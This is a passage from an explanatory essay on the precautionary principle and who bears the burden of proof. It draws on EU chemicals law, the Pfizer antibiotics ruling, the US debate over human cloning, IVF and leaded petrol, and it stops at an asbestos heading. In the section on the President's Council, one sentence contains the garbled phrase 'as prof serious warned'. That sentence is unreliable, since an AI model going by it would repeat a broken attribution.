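The European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), also shifts the burden of proof to companies, less strictly but for many more products. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its properties and hazards, with more data required for larger quantities. It may not sell the substance without registering it, hence the slogan "no data, no market". In the thirty years before REACH, by Sachs's count,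 European regulators had required only seventy risk assessments among more than 30,000 chemicals.

For most substances, REACH reverses only the burden of producing evidence. The agency doesn't certify that a registered chemical is safe, and authorities that want to restrict it still have to make a case. A stricter rule applies to substances "of very high concern", such as carcinogens and chemicals that build up in living things. Once the EU puts one of these on its authorisation list, companies need permission to keep selling or using it after a set date. An applicant must show that it can adequately control the risk or, failing that, that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable substitute exists. The applicant therefore weighs the costs and benefits, which an American agency would normally have to do itself.

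European legislators spared users most of the delay that drug approval causes by letting companies keep selling existing chemicals while they gathered the data. The last registration deadline was in 2018, and until then any dangerous chemicals among them could stay in use too. Regulators have also found gaps in many registrations, so requiring data as a condition of sale can still leave them with poor data.

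### Does the strong principle forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts acting before the science is certain, but he rejects the strong precautionary principle. He takes that principle to require regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that restrictions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids plausible risks forbids both using the technology and restricting it, and gives no guidance.

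In 2001 the American government considered cutting the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. By Sunstein's figures, the change would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. In a separate article, he raised the possibility that higher water bills would drive some households to private wells, which are often contaminated. The precautionary principle will therefore seem to demand the lower limit if someone thinks only about arsenic, and to forbid it if they think only about the wells.

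Sunstein argues that people usually consider only some of the risks when they judge a new technology. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, so the injuries a new product might cause trouble them more than the illnesses it might cure. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and to worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

Sachs replies that hardly anyone defends the principle in this form. Sunstein describes the strong version as "not limited to threats of serious or irreversible damage" in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of his argument. Sachs's own version covers only serious threats, and it makes restriction a default that the maker can overturn with evidence, as a drug company does when it completes its trials.

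Sachs adds that legislators can allow for competing risks when they write a rule. Critics of precaution often cite DDT, an insecticide that damages wildlife but also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants bans DDT in general, with an exception for countries that register to use it against mosquitoes. As for the wells, Sachs doubts that anyone could have estimated how many households would switch or how ill they would become. He thinks opponents can use an unmeasured side effect like this to block a rule against a known danger.

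His best example is the licensing of doctors. Every American state forbids people to practise medicine until they prove they are qualified. Legislators readily judged this to be the cautious course, even though licensing limits the supply of doctors and 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals when he wrote.

The example refutes the charge of paralysis, but it also supports part of Sunstein's case. Legislators require licences because they judge, surely correctly, that untrained surgeons would do more harm than the shortage does. To judge this, they must compare the risks on both sides, though only once for the whole profession rather than for each doctor. Sachs accepts such comparisons by legislators. He objects to making a regulator complete a full comparison before every restriction, and he has strong evidence. Under the old American chemicals law, the EPA had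 to weigh the costs and benefits of each proposed restriction and of the milder alternatives to it, and it restricted only five chemicals in thirty-five years.

### Plausible threats and proportionate measures

Sunstein would give up the precautionary principle because precaution applies to every option, including doing nothing. Stirling agrees that it does, but sees this as a reason to compare the options. Two philosophers have tried to work out how to compare them.

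In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner argues that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin, only under three conditions borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls. They must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and the other options must have possible outcomes that are unacceptable. Without such limits, the rule would keep people from crossing a road, since the worst outcome is death. Gardiner adds that the outcomes people consider must be realistic. A new dye for children's toys might meet these conditions if existing dyes work well enough. A new antibiotic probably wouldn't, because patients would care a great deal about the gain. Some writers make a separate argument for cases where the worst outcome is ruin for everyone.

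Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), relies on proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the rule used to justify it doesn't also count against it. Suppose the rule is to avoid anything that could, through a scientifically plausible mechanism, cause widespread death. A total ban on DDT in a country with malaria fails because it could itself cause widespread death, but a ban with an exception for mosquito control may pass. Efficiency then requires the government to choose the least costly measure that passes. Steel's test rules out some precautions for the reason Sunstein gives, but allows others.

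In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle, as a rule for choosing between actions, contradicts other requirements of rational choice. One of these is roughly that any loss of ordinary benefit can be balanced by some reduction in the chance of disaster. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* rejects this premise on the grounds that some harms and benefits may have no common scale. It also criticizes Peterson's treatment of uncertainty and his definition of the principle. Even if Peterson's proof is sound, it poses little problem for a legislature that limits its rule to plausible threats and proportionate measures, since that legislature doesn't have to put avoiding disaster ahead of everything else.

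The charge of paralysis therefore doesn't apply to the limited versions of the principle, though it does apply to the one Sunstein describes. Other objections still hold. People die when prior approval delays a good product, whoever has the burden of proof. Prior approval also requires expensive experts to review the evidence, and it doesn't help with epidemics or natural disasters, which have no maker to bear that burden. Sachs concedes the last two points and would reserve the strong principle for serious threats that milder methods can't handle. The complaint that the principle is vague is also partly right. Gardiner and Steel tell a government what to ask about a threat, but officials still have to decide how much evidence makes it plausible.

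The two sides are closer on that question than their language suggests. Sunstein would match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence a limit on use. Sachs criticizes the old American law for making the EPA meet the same standard of proof for a warning label as for a ban.

### The Pfizer ruling

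In a case about antibiotics in animal feed, European judges had to decide how much evidence is enough to justify a ban. Farmers mixed small doses into feed to make their animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, banned four of these antibiotics. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, so doctors would lose drugs they might need.

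One of the four was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Denmark had already banned it, although doctors there did not yet use that class of antibiotics on people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. It saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and said a full risk assessment would need figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. The Danes then submitted evidence of transfer from an experiment on live rats, which the committee dismissed as adding nothing new. Pfizer sued, as did Alpharma, which made another of the antibiotics. According to Times Higher Education, the companies accused the regulators of pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons.

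The Court of First Instance, then the lower of the EU's two courts, decided both cases in September 2002. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reports that the judges ruled that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or on "mere conjecture". Regulators must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as possible from independent experts. If they reject the experts' advice, they must give scientific reasons of at least comparable quality. But they don't have to prove that the risk is real or wait for the harm to occur, because a precautionary principle that made them wait would be pointless.

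The judges found that the Council had met this test. It had several studies of how resistance might spread, and resistance is virtually irreversible once it spreads. The judges rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

The Council won without reversing the burden of proof. It had to point to scientific evidence of a risk, though far less than the "clear and convincing" evidence Conko would require. The judges left political institutions to decide how much risk society should accept, and said they would intervene only if those institutions had made a manifest error in reading the science. This test was so lenient that the Council might well have won even if it had left virginiamycin on the market after reading the same rat experiment.

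## How was the burden of proof argued in the cloning debate?

When the debate about human cloning began in earnest in 1997, nobody had cloned a human being, so nobody could have documented harm to a human clone. In the Pfizer case, by contrast, farmers had used the antibiotics for years before the Council banned them, so both sides could study the drugs' effects.

That February, scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned an adult sheep by somatic cell nuclear transfer. (A somatic cell is any body cell other than an egg or sperm.) They removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, placed a cell from the sheep's udder next to it, and applied electrical pulses that fused the two and started the egg dividing. They then moved the embryo into another ewe, which carried it to term. The lamb, Dolly, had the same nuclear genes as the six-year-old sheep that supplied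 the cell, so she was roughly its identical twin, born years later.

### What "1 of 277" counts

People who warned against cloning a child often cited the odds of producing Dolly, 1 in 277. The figure is easy to misread as meaning that 276 lambs died or were deformed. Even a textbook page, Oxford University Press's *Genomic Equivalence and Cloning*, wrongly gives 277 as the number of embryos the researchers implanted.

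In fact, 277 is the number of eggs that fused with an udder cell. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997) report in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* that they recovered 247 of these after several days, and that only 29 had developed far enough to use. They put the 29 embryos into 13 ewes, one of which became pregnant and gave birth to Dolly. Nearly nine-tenths of the eggs had therefore failed before any ewe was pregnant, and no deformed lamb was born from an udder cell.

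The famous figure mostly measures how inefficient the method was. Outcomes during and after pregnancy are a better guide to the danger for a child. Wilmut and colleagues also cloned sheep from the cells of a fetus and an embryo. Across all three groups, scans found 21 fetuses, and the ewes lost 13 of them, or 62 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent after natural mating. Of four fetuses that died late in pregnancy, two had abnormal livers. Eight lambs were born alive, and one died within minutes. A table from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, shows that in an earlier Roslin experiment only two of five live-born lambs were still alive or healthy when the researchers published. These numbers are small, but chance can't easily explain a tenfold rise in fetal deaths.

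### A ban with an expiry date

President Clinton cut off federal money for human cloning within days and gave an advisory panel, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, ninety days to study the subject. The commission published *Cloning Human Beings* in June 1997. Its members disagreed about much of the ethics, but they all thought that trying to clone a child was unacceptably dangerous for the time being.

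The report's chapter *Ethical Considerations* placed "the burden of proof to justify such an experimental and potentially dangerous technique" on whoever wanted to carry it out. It pointed out that no doctor could use a new drug or device on people after a single preliminary study in animals. Women supplying eggs would have to take hormones, women carrying the embryos might miscarry repeatedly, and a child might be born with severe abnormalities.

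The commissioners also had biological reasons to think that cloning might go worse in humans than in sheep. An egg has to reset the adult cell's genes before the embryo starts using them. Human embryos start using them at the 4-to-8-cell stage, earlier than the 8-to-16-cell stage in sheep, which leaves less time for the reset. The adult cell may also have picked up mutations that would be present in every cell of the child's body. The commission had no human cases, so it relied on evidence from animals and reasoning about biological mechanisms.

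The commission still accepted that an American government has to justify interfering with people's choices. *Legal and Policy Considerations*, another chapter of the report, starts from a presumption in favour of individual freedom. That presumption is compatible with putting the burden of proof on the cloners if the state has to meet its own burden first. The state had to point to a serious danger, and the lost fetuses were enough for that. Anyone who wanted to clone a child then had to show that the danger had gone. The commissioners thought the physical risks would justify a ban even if American courts came to treat cloning as part of a fundamental right to have children. They were much less sure about psychological and social harms, which they called speculative. If courts did recognise such a right, a ban based on those harms would have to survive strict scrutiny, the test that California's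 video game law later failed.

The commission asked Congress to ban the cloning of a child for three to five years and to have an expert body report on the science and ethics before the ban expired. The commissioners worried that a permanent ban would outlast the evidence for it. Congress could repeal a ban, but repeal usually takes a strong lobby, and very few people would want to clone a child. With an expiry date, the ban's supporters would have to win a second vote to keep it. The commissioners admitted that a temporary ban might reassure the public less, and that the deadline might not coincide with any new evidence.

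Congress never enacted a temporary ban on cloning. A Senate bill failed on a procedural vote in February 1998, according to *Human Cloning and the Constitution* (1998), a law review article. California passed a five-year moratorium in 1997 to give itself time to evaluate the implications, then replaced it with a permanent ban in September 2002, a few months before it would have ended, according to Daar's *The Prospect of Human Cloning*. The deadline did make Californians reconsider, and a state advisory committee had reported in January 2002 in favour of continuing to ban reproductive cloning. But after this review, the legislature did not set another deadline that would make it reconsider the ban again.

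### Who had to show what

On 14 March 1997 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission heard three people who disagreed about the burden of proof: John Robertson, a law professor; Ruth Macklin, a bioethicist; and Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Chicago.

Robertson had taken up the question years before Dolly, in *Procreative Liberty and the State's Burden of Proof in Regulating Noncoital Reproduction* (1988). In his 1994 book *Children of Choice*, he argued that having children matters so much to people that anyone who wants to limit how they do it must show that the method would cause substantial harm. He thought cloning could be another way to have a child, but he did not defend every use of it. *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases be Prohibited* (2000) distinguishes two models of reproductive cloning and weighs the benefits and harms of each.

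Macklin was mainly concerned with psychological harm. In *U.S. News & World Report* that March, she wrote that "evidence, not mere surmise, is required" before anyone concludes that the burden of knowing one was cloned would outweigh the benefits of being alive. She told the commission that a supposed affront to human dignity was "a flimsy basis" for blocking research. But she titled her testimony "Why We Should Regulate—But Not Ban—the Cloning of Human Beings", so she did not think the state had to wait for children to be injured before it could act.

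In a paper for the commission, the philosopher Dan Brock wrote that people could plausibly claim cloning as part of a moral right to reproductive freedom, although he expected few of them to benefit much. He found the arguments for and against cloning too uncertain and too evenly balanced to settle the question. Another philosopher, Gregory Pence, was more confident. In *Who's Afraid of Human Cloning?* (1998), he compared the predictions about cloning with earlier ones about in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Most of the fears about IVF had proved wrong, and he saw no reason to presume the worst of parents who used cloning.

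In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay in *The New Republic* that June, Kass reversed the burden of argument, placing it on anyone who declares the "widespread repugnances of humankind to be mere timidity or superstition". He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, but he thought it sometimes expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. He asked whether anyone's horror at incest or at eating human flesh becomes suspect because they can't fully justify it. He also wanted cloning banned so that its supporters would have to show what great good it alone could do.

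Repugnance to cloning was widespread. According to Daar, 88 per cent of Americans told Gallup on 24 February 1997, the day after the news broke, that human cloning would be morally wrong. Presumably few of them were thinking about the loss of fetuses in sheep. Kass's rule is flawed because people have felt just as strongly about harmless things, such as interracial marriage. The commission wrote that repugnance may reflect wisdom but also "simple and thoughtless prejudice". Widespread disgust is a reason to look for an argument that others can examine. If nobody finds one after years of looking, the disgust should count for less, but under Kass's rule it would count just as much as before.

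### Claims that no injury record could settle

Opponents of cloning made several claims about harm. One was that cloning would kill fetuses and injure children. Evidence can settle that claim, and much of that evidence can come from animal experiments.

Psychological harm is harder to study. The philosopher Hans Jonas had argued in 1974 that a clone would know too much about herself, because an earlier twin had already lived a life with the same genes. She might feel that her future was settled. Researchers could test this only after cloned children had grown up, but in the meantime they could look at related cases. The commission noted that children born from donated eggs or sperm also have complicated families, and that there was no evidence that this had harmed them, although nobody had studied the matter carefully.

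Brock doubted that such feelings would violate anyone's rights. Suppose you drive past your neighbour's house in a car exactly like his, knowing that he will think you have stolen it and will cancel his plans to drive that day. You haven't violated his right to his car. Brock argued that, similarly, a clone who wrongly believes her future is fixed still has an open one. This is a good reply to the claim about rights, but it doesn't show that nothing bad has happened. The neighbour still lost a day's driving, and a child who grows up believing that her life is already decided may be unhappy even though the belief is false.

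Kass's main objection doesn't depend on whether cloning harms the people it creates. He told the commission that cloning would make a human being into "simply another one of the man made things". Even if a thousand cloned adults were all healthy and content, Kass could still say that their parents had treated them as products when they chose their genes. If the thousand were ill instead, that would be terrible, but it wouldn't support his point about making and begetting. Some replies to opponents of cloning can also be assessed without a medical study. In *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*, Kamm considers whether an exact copy would make a person replaceable. She answers that if someone killed her and supplied a perfect duplicate, this would not significantly compensate her for losing her life.

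A government that demands documented harm therefore rejects arguments like Kass's whatever their merits. A follower of Mill would say this is right, and it may be, but it is a moral position about what the law is for, and no standard of evidence can justify it. The commission considered a different position, from the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson. They would let the state limit liberty over a wrong that causes no particular injury, provided there is a convincing argument that the act is wrong, the wrong is serious, and the ban does no more harm than the act.

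The commissioners could not agree on whether cloning met those conditions, so they based their ban on safety. Their recommendation was unanimous, but its grounds were narrow. If cloning became safe, the agreed reason for the ban would no longer apply, and the original disagreement would remain. Daar argues that a ban on safe cloning would be unjustified, whether judged by its consequences or by people's duties, and would infringe a constitutional right to have children.

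### The first-trial puzzle

If a country restricts cloning only after somebody documents harm to a cloned child, children will have to be injured before it acts. A ban that lasts until human trials have shown cloning to be safe would never end, because it would also forbid the trials. Robertson told the commission that the first transfer of a cloned human embryo would take place before anyone knew whether it would succeed, and that some people thought this alone made it unethical.

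The commissioners conceded that nobody could know the risks to a child for certain without a human trial. They also agreed that demanding a guarantee of no risk would severely hamper new treatments, including those for infertility. They wanted much more animal research first. If Congress then let the ban lapse, human trials could begin, with independent review and informed consent.

The commissioners' answer is workable because it accepts strong evidence from animals in place of proof of safety in humans, but it is incomplete. They did not specify how many species researchers would have to clone, how long they would have to follow the animals, or what rate of abnormalities would be low enough. An obvious benchmark is ordinary reproduction, in which roughly 3 per cent of babies have a major birth defect. Researchers could at least compare the rate in cloned monkeys with that. Without any benchmark,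 opponents could prolong a ban indefinitely by asking for more animal studies.

The commissioners also made a weaker argument. They wrote that doctors may take risks with a new treatment because a patient is ill, but in cloning there is no patient until somebody creates one. Yet drug companies regularly test new drugs on healthy volunteers. Those trials are acceptable mostly because the volunteers agree to them and the risks are small. A cloned child could not agree to be conceived, but neither can any other child. So the argument depends on the size of the risk, and therefore on the evidence from animals.

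Some critics thought the commission was applying a double standard. A couple who both carry the gene for a fatal disease may legally conceive, although each child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting it. The report records this objection but doesn't really answer it. One possible answer is that the state could prevent those conceptions only by policing people's sex lives, while it can regulate a cloning clinic like any other clinic. That explains why the law might treat the two cases differently, but not why the risk to the child would be worse in one than the other.

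### The non-identity argument

Robertson also made an argument that would rule out harm to most cloned children by definition. It draws on a problem that the British philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On a common view, harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A cloned child would not have existed without the cloning, so even if she is born with a damaged liver, cloning has not harmed her unless her life is so bad that never existing would have been better. Robertson concluded that the first attempts should count as experiments for the child's benefit, which research rules treat more leniently.

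The argument has an odd consequence for anyone who insists on documented harm. On this definition, doctors could record a hundred cloned children with failing livers, trace every case to the cloning, and still not have documented harm to any child whose life was worth living.

The commissioners replied that people can't meaningfully compare existing with not existing. If they are right, Robertson can't claim that cloning benefits the child, but nobody can use the same comparison to claim that it makes her worse off. The commissioners added that Robertson's argument would excuse any amount of suffering if the child would otherwise never have been conceived. That is an overstatement, since Robertson could agree that a life can be worse than no life. But his argument would still excuse a great deal of suffering, which is reason enough to doubt it.

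Their best reply is in a footnote. Parfit himself did not accept that such choices are fine. One of his examples is a fourteen-year-old girl who wants a baby now. If she waits, she will have a different child, who will have a better start in life. Parfit thought she had a strong moral reason to wait, even though the first child could not complain of being made worse off. Most people who might use cloning would also have alternatives. The couple who carry a fatal gene could use donated sperm or eggs, test the fetus, or adopt. The reply doesn't cover people whose only choice is a cloned child or no child, but adoption and donation make that group very small.

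Regulators already ignore the non-identity argument, and they seem right to. Suppose a fertility drug caused heart defects in a third of the babies born to women who took it, and that none of those babies would have been conceived without it. Most of them would probably be glad to be alive, but no regulator would approve the drug on those grounds. An agency can count a damaged heart as an injury without asking whether the child would prefer not to exist. The argument also doesn't apply to the women who supply the eggs and carry the embryos, because they already exist and could be made worse off.

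### The President's Council

President George W. Bush replaced the commission with the President's Council on Bioethics and made Kass its chairman. In July 2002 its members unanimously called for an indefinite federal ban on cloning to produce children, whereas the earlier commission had asked for an expiry date. The National Academies had also recommended a ban that January, but wanted the government to reconsider it within five years, as the Congressional Research Service (2006) reports.

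The council split over research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never put it in a womb. Ten members wanted a four-year moratorium, and seven would have allowed the research under strict federal regulation. The majority argued that a pause would give the country time to gather scientific evidence, debate the question and design rules. But a moratorium stops the research that would provide the most direct evidence, as prof serious warned about restrictions in general. Scientists could still learn from animals and other stem cells. The members mainly disagreed about whether it is wrong to create a human embryo and destroy it, which no experiment could settle.

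The same disagreement stopped Congress from passing any ban. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to forbid both kinds of cloning, but the Senate could not agree on whether to include research. Almost nobody in Washington defended cloning children. Even the biotechnology industry opposed it, and its chief lobbyist called it "simply too unsafe technically" in *Testimony of Carl B. Feldbaum Before the Senate Commerce Committee*. Companies may have found cloning children easy to give up because they had little interest in it and hoped to profit from cloned cells.

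The FDA had meanwhile claimed the power to stop cloning under existing law. In a 1998 letter, it said that researchers needed its permission to create a human being by cloning, and that it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". In effect, this put the burden of proof on researchers. But private fertility clinics might never have seen the letter. It went only to the boards that review research at universities and hospitals, and no further action followed, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*.

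### Cloned animals since Dolly

Scientists have since cloned more than twenty species of mammal, including cattle, pigs, horses and dogs. They have become better at it, but clones still die before or soon after birth much more often than other animals. Cloned calves and lambs are sometimes far too large, with abnormal placentas and organs.

The outlook for clones that survive birth is better than many people expected. The commissioners had wondered whether a clone made from an old cell would age early. When vets put Dolly down in 2003, at the age of six, it looked like a sign of early ageing, but she had a viral lung disease that is common in sheep. *Healthy ageing of cloned sheep* (2016), by Kevin Sinclair and colleagues, reported normal blood pressure and metabolism and mostly mild arthritis in thirteen cloned sheep aged seven to nine, four of them from the same cells as Dolly. The sample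 was small, and all the sheep had survived the dangerous period around birth, but the result counts against the fear of premature ageing.

Monkeys are a closer comparison to humans. In *Cloning of Macaque Monkeys by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2018), Zhen Liu and colleagues in Shanghai reported putting 79 embryos cloned from a fetus's cells into 21 surrogate mothers and obtaining two healthy babies. They also put embryos cloned from an adult's cells into 42 surrogates. Twenty-two became pregnant, but only two babies were born alive, and both soon died. Scientists at the same institute have since cloned monkeys from a young animal's cells, again with many failures. In 2024 they reported a healthy rhesus monkey, the only live birth from 113 cloned embryos, after replacing the cells that would have formed its placenta.

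These results support the commission's judgement about safety. If Congress had passed a ban that lapsed every five years, it would have had good reason to renew the ban each time. The commission's ban would also have done little to stop people from learning more, because it covered only attempts to create a child and left scientists free to work on animals.

Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. A company linked to a religious sect announced one in December 2002 but never produced any evidence. So after nearly thirty years, there is still no documented harm to a cloned human. Despite the deaths of cloned monkeys, a government that strictly required documented harm before restricting a technology would have to let a clinic attempt human cloning now.

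### Meat and milk from clones

Livestock cloning had documented harms, but governments still disagreed about what to do. In January 2008 the FDA concluded that food from cloned cattle, pigs and goats, and from the offspring of any cloned livestock, is as safe as other food. That July, the European Food Safety Authority found no sign that meat or milk from cloned cattle and pigs, or from their offspring, differed in safety from ordinary meat and milk, but it cautioned that the data were limited.

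Both agencies also recorded harm to the animals. The European experts found that a significant proportion of clones suffered ill health, often severe and sometimes fatal. The FDA found much the same problems but stressed that they also occur, less often, with other methods of assisted breeding. It did not regard the ethics of cloning as part of its job.

American farmers may now sell food from the offspring of clones without a label. The Department of Agriculture asked them to keep the clones themselves out of the food supply for a transitional period. In Europe, an ethics group advising the European Commission saw no convincing argument for producing food from clones, given how much the animals suffered. The Commission proposed a ban on cloning farm animals in 2013, and the European Parliament voted in 2015 to extend it to the clones' descendants and to food from them. National governments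 would not accept the extension, and the proposals did not become law. In the European Union, food from a clone still needs approval before anyone can sell it, but food from a clone's offspring does not.

The two governments had similar evidence about food safety and animal welfare. They differed mainly over whether a food regulator should consider the suffering of calves. Even good evidence of harm therefore won't settle a dispute between people who disagree about whose harm counts.

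### The IVF comparison

IVF is the best precedent for defenders of cloning, because people had opposed it on much the same grounds. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work of Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, partly because it wanted the method tested in monkeys first. Kass argued that year in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that implanting embryos fertilized in the laboratory might be an unethical experiment on the unborn. In 1972 the theologian Paul Ramsey went further, arguing that researchers could never ethically begin because they could never rule out damage without risking it.

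Edwards and Steptoe continued with private money, and Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy in July 1978. Within weeks, a majority of Americans told Gallup that they approved of the technique. More than ten million children have since been born through IVF. If governments had adopted Ramsey's rule, none of those children would exist, and nobody would know that Ramsey had been too pessimistic.

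Pence is right that critics raised similar objections to IVF and cloning, but the evidence against cloning was stronger. By 1971 scientists had used IVF to produce apparently normal rabbits and mice, and critics objected that nobody had shown it to be safe in people or monkeys. Cloning's critics could point to deaths in nearly every species that scientists tried to clone. IVF is therefore a good argument against demanding proof of safety before a first trial, but a poor one for going ahead when the animal trials have gone badly.

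IVF has also turned out to carry some risk. IVF babies are more likely than others to be premature or underweight. Sargisian and colleagues (2024) compared about 172,000 children born after assisted reproduction in four Nordic countries with more than seven million others. Major heart defects occurred in 1.84 per cent of the first group and 1.15 per cent of the second, and a difference remained after adjusting for the mother's age, smoking and some illnesses. Whatever made the parents infertile may explain part of that difference. Later development looks reassuring. Kennedy and colleagues (2023) found that IVF children in the Australian state of Victoria did as well at school as similar children conceived naturally.

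No study of a few dozen early IVF babies could have detected such a small difference in heart defects. Researchers needed decades of records from national birth registers. Twins and triplets were a more obvious problem. Doctors used to transfer several embryos at once, and multiple births are much more dangerous. Sweden and Belgium responded in 2003 with rules that made single-embryo transfer the norm for many patients. Twin births fell sharply, and patients could still have IVF.

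## How did earlier technologies fare when restricted early or late?

Governments let IVF spread and tightened the rules once they had evidence, which worked fairly well. Much the same approach went badly with leaded petrol and asbestos. Scientists and governments acted before anyone had documented harm from recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, or from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in spray cans and refrigerators.

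| Technology | First warning | First documented harm | First restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922, from public health scientists | 1924, deaths of workers making the additive | Local bans in 1924; lasting US limits from 1973 | The last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021 |
| Asbestos | 1898, from a British factory inspector | 1900, death of a factory worker | 1931, British rules on factory dust | Bans in many countries, partial in the US; people still die of old exposures |
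| Recombinant DNA | 1971, from biologists | None traced to the laboratory work | 1974, a voluntary pause; US guidelines in 1976 | Most of the rules relaxed by the early 1980s |
| CFCs | 1974, from two chemists | 1985, the Antarctic ozone hole | 1978, US ban on most CFC spray cans | Worldwide phase-out; the ozone layer is slowly recovering |

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, the noise fuel makes when it burns too violently in the cylinder. Knocking had kept designers from building more efficient engines. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924 men who made the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died. Workers had died at other plants too, and New York City and several other places banned the fuel.

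The Surgeon General, who headed the US Public Health Service, had no power to ban leaded gasoline nationally. He called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925, and the Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the debate almost word for word. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation had suspended sales two weeks before the conference. Nobody seriously denied that the concentrated additive could kill. People disagreed about whether lead from exhausts would poison the public, and no one could identify a pedestrian it had poisoned.

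Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who worked with the company, promised that it would stop selling the fuel for good if anyone showed "an actual hazard". But he said such an important material should be judged "solely on the basis of facts", which for him excluded opinions. Frank Howard, speaking for the company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might one day make a gallon of petrol go twice as far. He thought giving it up out of fear would be an unheard-of blunder.

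Joseph Aub, who studied lead poisoning at Harvard, estimated that cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year over the country if all American petrol contained the additive. He wasn't sure that this would poison anyone, but he wanted the company to prove that it wouldn't before sales resumed. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, calculated that a person on a busy New York street might inhale half a milligram of lead in ten hours. One authority thought that twice that amount every day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson also expected 999 out of 1,000 doctors to miss a slight case.

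Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial disease, asked the chemists to find a substitute for the lead in gasoline. She pointed out that Britain had replaced a toxic varnish for fighter planes during a war, after only twelve deaths. Industry executives claimed that there was no alternative to lead, which was false, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. Alcohol also stopped engine knock, though a fuel company couldn't patent it.

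These early forecasts were roughly right about the danger but wrong about much of the detail. By about 1970 Americans were burning more than 200,000 tons of lead a year, well above Aub's figure. Henderson's figure for street air was much too high, judging by later measurements. He also expected recognisable lead poisoning, but the main damage was slightly lower intelligence in millions of children and more heart disease in adults.

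The delegates also argued about whether the fuel had to be on sale to be studied. A Pennsylvania official said that investigators would have nothing to study if nobody sold it. Haven Emerson, of Columbia University, replied that investigators could test people who used the fuel without reopening sales to everyone.

The delegates unanimously endorsed the temporary halt in sales and asked for a publicly funded study by seven experts. The resulting report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided it was properly regulated. The experts had examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and knew this was a small number over a short time. They warned that even the slight storage of lead they had observed might eventually cause chronic disease, and that the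 investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

The European Environment Agency recounts that sales of leaded gasoline resumed in 1926 and that nearly all research for several decades came from the industry and scientists it sponsored. Experts had asked the government to collect the data, but the companies that demanded data paid for it instead. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, traces the industry's voluntary self-regulation to the position Kehoe took in 1925.

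Kehoe's comparison groups also made harm harder to see. At the conference he reported finding lead in the excreta of people who had never been near leaded petrol, and concluded that similar amounts in exposed people were unimportant. Aub objected that his own tests found none in ordinary New Englanders. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that typical Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their remote ancestors, which would mean that Kehoe's comparison groups had also been exposed to lead.

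In 1970 Congress let the EPA control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages. Manufacturers sued, arguing that the law required proof of actual harm. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that something can endanger people without harming them, as when a hurricane threatens a town and then misses it. He held that the EPA had to find a significant risk, and that the graver the harm, the less probable it had to be. The dissenting judges thought the agency had not shown that lead from exhausts, rather than from food and old paint, endangered anyone. Congress sided with Wright in 1977 and changed the wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

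Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, closely following the decline in the use of leaded petrol. Some of the decline in use was unrelated to the health rule, because lead ruins the catalytic converters fitted to new cars. The fall in blood lead was better evidence than the EPA had been able to show the court, but researchers could collect it only because use of the fuel was falling. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, though small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

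### Asbestos

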